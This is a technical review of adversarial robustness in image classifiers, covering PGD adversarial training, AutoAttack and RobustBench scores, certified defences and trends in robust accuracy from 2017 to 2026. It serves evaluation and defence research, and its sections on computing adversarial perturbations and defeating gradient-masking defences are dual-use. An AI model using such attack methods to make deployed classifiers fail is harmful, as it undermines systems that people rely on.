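# Forecasting Adversarial Robustness: Scaling Laws, Measured Progress and the Record of Past Predictions

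## What robust accuracy measures and how it is tested

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for pictures with changes too slight for a person to see, computed to make a neural network give a different answer. Pictures altered to cause errors in one network often caused errors in others, even networks trained on different images.

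Researchers usually measure adversarial robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% (its share of correct answers on unaltered images) may have a robust accuracy of 50%, or of zero. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 90%, because an image that the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure. Most forecasts in this field are of robust accuracy, so any flaws in how researchers measure it also affect the forecasts.

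### The budget and the attacker

Researchers test robust accuracy mainly on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog and truck, while ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The limit on how much an attacker may change these numbers is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each number by up to 8, or about 3% of the brightness range. On ImageNet it is usually 4/255. Both budgets use the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Some work instead uses the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change, and a score under one norm cannot substitute for a score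 under the other.

Robustness tests set a budget for how much an attacker can change a picture, because an attacker with no limit could paste a truck over a frog and change the correct answer. Changes within the budget are assumed to be small enough to leave the picture's true class the same. Real attackers need not respect any such limit, and for that reason Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the setting highly limited in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They still defend it because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A model that withstands small changes may still fail against realistic ones, so a high score on these benchmarks does not prove that it is safe in use.

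The standard attacker is also a white-box attacker, one who knows the model completely, including its parameters and any defence. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only an easily replaced key secret. The attacker's knowledge greatly affects measured accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 model against the same seven-step attack in three settings. The model's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker had full knowledge of it, 64.2% when the attacker computed the image changes on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had been trained without any defence. On clean images, the model's accuracy was 87.3%.

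### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

The model in that experiment was a product of adversarial training, which is still the basis of most defended classifiers. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, δ the change the attacker adds, S the set of changes within the budget and 𝔼 the average over the images. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most, which is the part inside the brackets. The trainer picks the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss, which is the part outside them. Ordinary training has only the outer part.

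Nobody knows how to solve the inner part exactly for a large network. Trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The step changes every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

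Suppose three colour values of an image are originally 100, 200 and 50, and the attacker uses a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, as Mądry and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. After a few steps, the values are 107, 195 and 50, and the gradient there is 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, so the values change by +2, −2 and +2, to 109, 193 and 52. The first value is now 9 away from its original 100, which exceeds the budget, so the projection sets it back to 108. The attacker then computes a new gradient at 108, 193 and 52 and takes the next step.

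Each time an image came up in training, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps from a random starting point within the budget, then updated the parameters on the attacked image. This requires about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. It also lowered clean accuracy, which was 95.2% when they trained the same architecture on unaltered images.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

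To measure robust accuracy, a tester attacks the finished model and measures the share of images it still classifies correctly, so the score depends on the attack as much as on the model. When Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model, the same network scored 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

Running an attack for more steps does not fix all of its weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which most testers also used to guide the attack. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow, even though the network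 may be as fragile as any other. Dividing all of the network's output scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of its answers. In Croce and Hein's tests, one published network kept 79.67% accuracy against an attack guided by cross-entropy and 40.22% against their full set of attacks.

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks run in turn, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. The network fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. The first two attacks are versions of PGD that begin with steps of twice the budget and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between the network's output scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The last, Square Attack, makes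 random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

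Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test. The organisers usually run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at the fixed budgets given above. They exclude models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because these features tend to disable standard attacks without adding much robustness. The leaderboard also lists a "best known" score, the lowest that any attack has produced on that model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, published from 2018 to 2024, and 30 ImageNet models. The clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models is on average 7.6 points lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*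 (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains RobustBench's standard tool.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently) even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because every failure it finds is real but it may miss others.

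Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It counts only the images for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the correct answer, and proof methods fail on many images that are in fact safe. The proofs cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet, and *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts this with tests that use a fixed list of attacks. For classifiers that add random noise to the input, testers estimate the bound by sampling, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows how to make it hold with any chosen probability below 1.

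Ten imaginary test images make the arithmetic plain.

| Images | Does a harmful change within the budget exist? | Result of the attack | Result of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No | Finds nothing | Succeeds |
| 5 and 6 | No | Finds nothing | Fails |
| 7 | Yes | Finds nothing | Fails |
| 8 and 9 | Yes | Finds it | Fails |
| 10 | The model is wrong without any change | Not needed | Not possible |

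Seven of the ten images survive the attack, so the measured robust accuracy is 70%. Four have a proof, so the certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is 60%, but a tester sees only the last two columns, where image 7 has the same results as images 5 and 6. A better attack might succeed on image 7 and lower the measured accuracy to 60%, and a better proof method might prove that images 5 and 6 are robust and raise the certified accuracy to 60%.

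The bounds are sometimes close. Croce and Hein report a model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a proven accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. A measured accuracy below the certified one for the same model, norm and budget would mean there was an error in the proof or the code. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack to check for this and finds no violation.

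On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy under attack and the highest certified accuracy usually belong to different networks, so the two figures do not bracket the true robust accuracy of either one. If both use the same norm and perturbation budget, they do bracket the true robust accuracy of the most robust existing network, which is at least the highest certified accuracy and at most the highest accuracy under attack.

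### Why scores from different years do not line up

A score under attack is an upper bound, so a later attack can lower it without any change to the model. The largest drop in the RobustBench paper is for a model whose designers reported 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered its score to 18.50%, and the organisers lowered it further to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one. Corrections of a few points are more typical. For example, Croce and Hein lowered the score of a model by Mądry and colleagues from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

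Robust accuracy figures copied from the original papers therefore reflect changes in the attacks as well as in the models. Earlier papers that used weaker attacks report scores that are too high relative to later ones, so a trend fitted to these scores understates progress. Even small departures from the standard test can change the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the four attacks and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. This doesn't affect comparisons within a table where every model is tested the same way, but it can distort comparisons with the leaderboard, where only 0.7 points separated the two best CIFAR-10 entries in 2021.

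Running one test on every model, old and new, removes this distortion, and only scores obtained that way belong in one time series. Designers may still, knowingly or not, build models that happen to suit the test, which would make recent scores too high and overstate progress. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. They concluded that this work cannot be automated, whereas AutoAttack is automatic by design. RobustBench's organisers try to contain the problem by inviting outside attacks and flagging any model on which Square Attack does clearly better than the gradient-based attacks, a common sign that the gradients are misleading.

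Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack does not show how far its bound is from the worst case, so a high score may come from a strong model or a weak attack. Their own attack ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models under the ℓ∞ norm. The gap is probably small for the best adversarially trained models, as far as known attacks can show. Adding another strong attack lowered the AutoAttack scores of the three top CIFAR-10 entries of 2021 by no more than 0.06 points. The choice of perturbation budget, ε, may matter more. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε on ImageNet, each of the ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking, so a projection made at one budget may not hold at another.

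### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest way to project robust accuracy is to plot the best score under one test against the date and extend the line. This requires no theory of why scores rise, but it assumes that whatever drove past gains, such as larger models and more training images, will continue at a similar pace. Because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the gains must eventually slow.

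Other researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a formula relating performance to compute, and extend it to amounts of compute that nobody has tried. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses this method to estimate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10, which it puts near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs). The formula doesn't include dates, so predicting when this will happen also requires a guess about when someone will use that much compute on images 32 pixels wide.

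Human forecasters, who may be competing for a prize, give a number or a probability for a specific date. They can account for things a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or declining interest in the benchmark. Outsiders have no formula to inspect beforehand and can only compare the forecast with the outcome, which requires a question that specifies the dataset, norm, budget and attack in advance. The model whose measured robust accuracy fell from 52.4% to 18.50% and then to 7.40% would have had three defensible answers to a question without those details.

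## Robust accuracy under attack from 2017 to 2026

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 rose from 44.04% for a 2017 network to 73.71% for a 2024 network. Both figures come from RobustBench, which tests old and new models with the same attacks, so the rise isn't due to an easier test. Most of the record holders in between are WideResNets, a family of image networks named by depth and width, so a WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the width of the basic design. Networks of the same size appear on the leaderboard year after year with different training, and comparing them gives a rough idea of where the gains came from.

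### A new loss and more photographs, 2017 to 2021

The 44.04% belongs to a WideResNet-34-10 by Mądry and colleagues. Two years later, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) raised the score of the same architecture to 53.08% without any new images, by changing the loss. The new loss, called TRADES, has two terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

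CE is the cross-entropy loss of the network f on the clean image x with its correct label y. KL measures how far the network's output probabilities move when the attacker adds the change δ, and β sets the weight of this second term. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images alone, whereas TRADES lets a trainer balance accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. According to RobustBench, the TRADES entry uses a slightly smaller budget, about 7.9/255, but the difference is too small to explain a gain of nine points, which no later change of method has matched.

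Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Adversarial training needs a label for every image, so a first network predicts labels for the new photographs, and adversarial training treats those predictions as correct. Their WideResNet-28-10 scores 59.53%, 6.45 points more than the TRADES network, despite having fewer layers.

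*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (October 2020) has several leaderboard entries that separate the effects of training, size and data quite well. With additional photographs, its WideResNet-28-10 scores 62.80%, which is 3.27 points more than Carmon and colleagues got from a network of the same size, because the training recipe was better. A much larger WideResNet-70-16 adds another 3.08 points, scoring 65.88% with the photographs, but it scores only 57.20% without them.

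In March 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reached 66.58% with a network of the same size. It used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another to make the training set more varied.

### Generated images, 2021 to 2024

Two 2021 papers also tried replacing the outside photographs with images from a generative model. *Fixing Data Augmentation* reached 64.25% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 and one million generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million and reached 66.11%, half a percentage point below the record set with real photographs.

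*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million generated images. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number, since a WideResNet-28-10 scores 67.31% with 20 million of the newer images and 63.44% with 100 million of the older ones. Longer training may explain part of this difference, but the leaderboard does not list training length.

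Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Against a 40-step PGD attack, the model's accuracy was 56.85% when trained on real images alone, 73.77% with a mixture of 90% generated images and 73.56% with generated images alone. Adding real images to the 50 million generated ones therefore made almost no difference, although the generator had learned from real images.

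*Robust Principles* (2023) changed the WideResNet architecture and raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. This 0.38-point gain is weak evidence of progress, because a score near 71% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.45 points from the choice of images alone. Testing both networks on the same images does make the comparison somewhat more precise.

The current top model on the leaderboard comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which used a fitted scaling law to divide compute between network size and number of images. It gained about one point over *Better Diffusion Models* with the same compute and a network about a third of the size. That smaller network appears to be the WideResNet-82-8 that RobustBench lists at 71.59%. The paper then trained a larger WideResNet-94-16 on 300 million generated images, using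 more than 10²¹ FLOPs, and reached 73.71%.

The table lists the main steps and omits some short-lived records, such as 60.04% in 2020. The last row is the designers' own measurement.

| Year | Work | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | PGD adversarial training |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | New loss |
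| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.88% | Better recipe, larger network |
| 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.58% | CutMix |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | Better generated images |
| 2023 | *Robust Principles* | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | Modified architecture |
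| 2024 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Better split of compute, then more compute |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Transformer, longer training |

### Claims above 73.71%

MeanSparse, a method from June 2024, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than any model in the table. It is an operator added to a trained network, here the WideResNet-94-16 above, to suppress small variations in the network's internal signals. Bunzel ranks it first based on AutoAttack alone. However, RobustBench also lists a stronger attack that lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.10%. This attack computes gradients using a smooth substitute for the operator, so the operator no longer obscures the direction in which the loss rises.

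The corrected score is slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. Adding the operator to the *Robust Principles* network also raised its score under AutoAttack, from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the score fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the unmodified network. In all three cases, the apparent gain arose because AutoAttack was less effective against networks with the operator, so MeanSparse does not belong in the record.

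The 74.97% reported by Wu and colleagues is harder to judge because they ran AutoAttack themselves and the leaderboard did not include their model as of April 2026. Their network has no added component like MeanSparse, and they trained it with TRADES in the usual way, so there is no particular reason to expect a large correction. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the 71.07% of *Robust Principles*, but their result is only 1.26 points above the 2024 record.

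In April 2026, the leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024, and Bunzel found the same in July. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the WideResNet-94-16 of 2024 as number one. The leaderboard lacks at least one higher published claim and may lack others, so on its own it would show no progress after 2024 even if there had been some.

### Gains from method and gains from scale

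The steps from 2017 to 2024 add up to 29.67 points. About 13.9 of these came from changes in training method, namely the TRADES loss, the 2020 recipe, CutMix and the better split of compute. More or better images contributed about 10.6 points, and larger networks with longer training about 5.2. (This count leaves out *Robust Principles*, because the 2024 record holder used an ordinary WideResNet.)

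The division is rough, because a step's value depends on the steps before it. Additional photographs added 6.45 points over TRADES for Carmon and colleagues, but 8.68 points for the largest network in *Uncovering the Limits*. A large network without enough images gains little from its size. Better generated images also take compute to produce, so one could count part of their contribution as scale.

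Method's share of the gains fell after 2020, and this fall is clearer than the exact shares. Method contributed 12.3 of the 21.8 points gained up to October 2020, but only 1.6 of the 7.8 points gained from then until 2024. WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without additional images of any kind show the same slowdown. The best new entry scored 44.04% in 2017, 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020, 58.04% in 2022 and 57.30% in 2024. A 2017 forecast that considered only larger networks and more data would have missed over half of the gains of the next three years, while the same forecast made in 2020 would have missed much less.

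Wu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. After 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), their smaller transformer scored 71.31% and a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many parameters scored 70.69%, so changing the architecture gained about 0.6 points. A larger transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, and the smaller one scored 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. Based on the reported training speeds, that run took about 16 times as much computing time as the smaller transformer's 2,000-epoch run and scored 3.66 points higher.

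The transformer also needed a different optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's parameters. With the usual WideResNet optimiser, its clean accuracy was only 75.06%. Switching to the new optimiser raised a WideResNet-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the switch doesn't explain the transformer's lead over WideResNets.

### How the choice of measure changes the trend

Whether progress has slowed depends on the measure and the models included. The next table splits the record at 2020 and uses calendar years, so the rates are approximate. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. The third and fourth rows count only models that RobustBench lists as using no extra data, a category that allows generated images but not outside photographs.

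| Measure | 2017 to 2020 | 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year, all models | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Yearly fall in robust error, all models | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| Points gained per year, no outside photographs | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Yearly fall in robust error, no outside photographs | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Yearly fall in the distance to 90%, all models | 19.3% | 9.3% |

For all models, the yearly gain in points fell by almost three quarters. The rate of reduction in robust error fell by less, because each point is a larger share of the error when less error remains. The slowdown is smaller still, to about half the earlier rate, if the highest attainable score is assumed to be about 90%, the estimate of human performance on this benchmark (last row).

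Without outside photographs, the yearly gain in points hardly changed after 2020, and robust error fell faster. Both series end at the same network, because the 2024 record holder used only generated images, but in 2020 the score was 65.88% with outside photographs and 57.20% without. Generated images then raised the second series to 66.11% in 2021, closing most of the gap between the two series. From 2021 to 2024 it rose by only 2.5 points a year. The steady average therefore comes from one large jump followed by a slower rise, and a straight line through it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

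The average gain also depends on the end date. Extending the full record to 2026 lowers the average gain since 2020 from 2.0 to 1.3 points a year if only leaderboard entries count, or to 1.5 if Wu and colleagues' score is included. Both figures assume that nobody has published a higher score since, which cannot be confirmed from the leaderboard because it is inactive.

### The gap to clean accuracy

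Robust error includes images that a network gets wrong even without an attack. For the 2017 network, these made up 12.86 points of robust error, and images it got wrong only when attacked made up the other 43.10. For the 2024 network, the figures were 6.32 and 19.97 points. Most of the progress was in resisting attacks, but more than a fifth came from better accuracy on clean images.

Undefended networks are still more accurate on clean images. Bunzel puts the clean accuracy of the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at 99.50%, and the average for the ten defended models with the highest AutoAttack scores at 93.65%. The best undefended accuracy was already 99.37% in 2019, so the gap has narrowed because defended models have improved. Wu and colleagues' best transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, less than four points below the best undefended classifier.

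Part of the remaining loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. People who train with TRADES usually expect a higher β to lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on their smaller transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%, peaking at a β of 3. A β of 5, which works best for WideResNets, would have lowered this network's clean accuracy by almost a point without making it more robust.

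### ImageNet and web-scale training

The largest recent gain in the ImageNet record at 4/255 came from scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% clean accuracy with a vision transformer of about a billion parameters. The best earlier network in the paper's comparison, a Swin-L transformer, reached 59.6% under AutoAttack. Robust error therefore fell by 28% in one step, while the lowest robust error on CIFAR-10 fell by 23% from 2020 to 2024.

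AdvXL's training set combined ImageNet with DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion pictures from the web. The web pictures have captions instead of class labels, so the researchers trained the network to match each attacked picture to its caption. To turn the captions into lists of numbers, they used a fixed text encoder from CLIP, an existing model that relates pictures to text.

To save compute, the researchers did most of the training on shrunken images, 84 pixels wide for the largest models, with an attack of only one or two steps. They then trained briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. This second stage is essential, and in a test with a smaller network it raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. The final run used about 12 times the compute of the earlier Swin-L. The researchers estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken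 about 20 times more compute than the final run.

Wang and colleagues also varied network size, data and training length separately, measuring accuracy against 20-step PGD:

- With only ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, moving from a large to a huge transformer more than tripled the compute and raised accuracy from 54.7% to 54.9%.
- Adding ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million images, raised the large network to 56.1% with the same amount of training.
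- Longer training on that collection took it to 58.3%, and the huge network reached 60.5%.
- With DataComp-1B and still longer training, the huge network reached 68.2%, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit.

Larger networks therefore helped much more when they had more varied images to learn from, as on CIFAR-10. A forecast can also depend heavily on which factors the forecaster assumes will grow. Extrapolating from the first comparison alone would have predicted almost no further gain from compute.

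The public leaderboard does not reflect this result. In Bunzel's survey of July 2026, the highest ImageNet entry on RobustBench has 62.12%, nearly nine points less than AdvXL. Of the 30 ImageNet models there, 29 use no additional training data, so the leaderboard mostly measures what researchers can achieve with ImageNet's own images. Its top entry is a Swin-L with MeanSparse added. If the stronger attack that lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 scores works here too, the entry's true robust accuracy may be close to the 59.6% of the ordinary Swin-L. AdvXL's score comes from the standard subset of 5,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is far smaller than its 11-point lead over the ordinary Swin-L.

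Very large training sets don't provide the same protection by themselves. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 existing models whose training sets range from 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. One test, ImageNet-C, uses pictures with ordinary damage such as noise and blur. DINOv2-B, trained on 142 million images, failed on 19.3% of them, while SigLIP-B, which is in the same size class but was trained on 22 billion, failed on 37.5%. These results are a reason not to credit AdvXL's gain to the number of images alone, though they can't extend the ImageNet record because they aren't AutoAttack scores.

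### Attacks that training did not cover

A network trained against one kind of change may still be weak against another. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested it against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few pixels. AdvXL scored 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained network. Against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75, it scored 46.7%, compared with 33.8% for the earlier network. These leads of 14.2 and 12.9 points are slightly larger than its lead under ℓ∞, so the benefit of the extra scale was not limited to the type of attack used in training.

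Image size affects these comparisons. The earlier network, a ConvNeXt-L, scored 56.2% under ℓ2 and 33.8% under ℓ1 on images 320 pixels wide. At 224 pixels, it scored 47.0% and 22.2%, although its ℓ∞ score was only 1.7 points lower. A larger image has more pixels, so a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows a smaller average change to each one. AdvXL finished its training on images 336 pixels wide, so the 320-pixel result is the fairer comparison. Against the 224-pixel result, AdvXL would have appeared to gain more than 23 points under either norm, with much of that gain due to image size.

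Most leaderboard scores cover only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks at several budgets, and argues that this exposes worst-case failures that the usual score misses. The strongest model it tests is the 2023 network from *Better Diffusion Models*, so the study does not show whether the gains since then carry over to other kinds of attack.

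## How robustness is certified and how far certified accuracy has risen

Certified accuracy, which counts only images with a robustness proof, is much lower than accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in recent comparisons is about 42%, while the record under attack is 73.71%. These proofs come mainly from interval bounds, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, and each method suits some norms and network sizes better than others.

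### Interval bounds

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the images available to an attacker form a box, since each colour value may lie anywhere within ε of its original value. Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes this box through the network and computes, at each layer, a range certain to contain every possible output. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with a toy network:

$$y = 2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

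ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, and the ReLU output and y both lie between 0 and 2, so no attacker can make y negative. In a full layer with weights W, a box with centre c and half-width r becomes a box with centre Wc and half-width |W|r (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

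The ranges are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the outputs of a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results. The true sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4. According to Mao and colleagues, this error grows exponentially with depth.

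Researchers therefore train networks to suit the proof. An IBP loss replaces the network's actual scores with the worst ones the box allows, so that training narrows the ranges. Used alone, it restricts the network so much that accuracy suffers. A 2024 method called MTL-IBP mixes it with the loss on images attacked by PGD:

$$L=(1-\tau)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\tau\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

A larger τ makes the network easier to certify but gives it less freedom. After training, a slower and more exact program, called the verifier, carries out the final proof.

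### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L times r. If a classifier's scores have a known constant, the lead of the top score over the runner-up gives a safe radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state it for the ℓ2 norm as

$$R=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

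where F_y is the top score and F_j the score of another class. The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. With L = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35. For the usual certified budget on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 length of 36/255 or about 0.14, the correct class needs a lead of 0.20.

A large lead doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erases it. On the same image, a Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24.

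The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 2 could give the whole network a constant of 1,024. Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also change the training loss so that it keeps rewarding a larger lead after the answer is correct. Certifying an image then takes no more computation than classifying it once.

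### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing wraps a certificate around an existing network, the base classifier, and makes no assumption about its layers. The procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to each. The noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.
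2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower limit p on the share this label would win over infinitely many copies.
4. Certify the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a share of 90% it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.32. (This version counts all other votes as one rival class, and a more general formula uses the runner-up's share.)

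The formula comes from the worst base classifier consistent with the vote. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, and an attacker who moves the image that far produces a tie.

A finite sample limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that the true share of copies receiving that label exceeds about 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

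A later method, diffusion-denoised smoothing, adds noise to an image, removes it with a pretrained diffusion model and classifies the result (*Beyond Classification*, 2025). The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so researchers can use strong existing networks without retraining them. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows a design that Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others introduced in 2022, and uses an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy.

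### Certificates at different budgets

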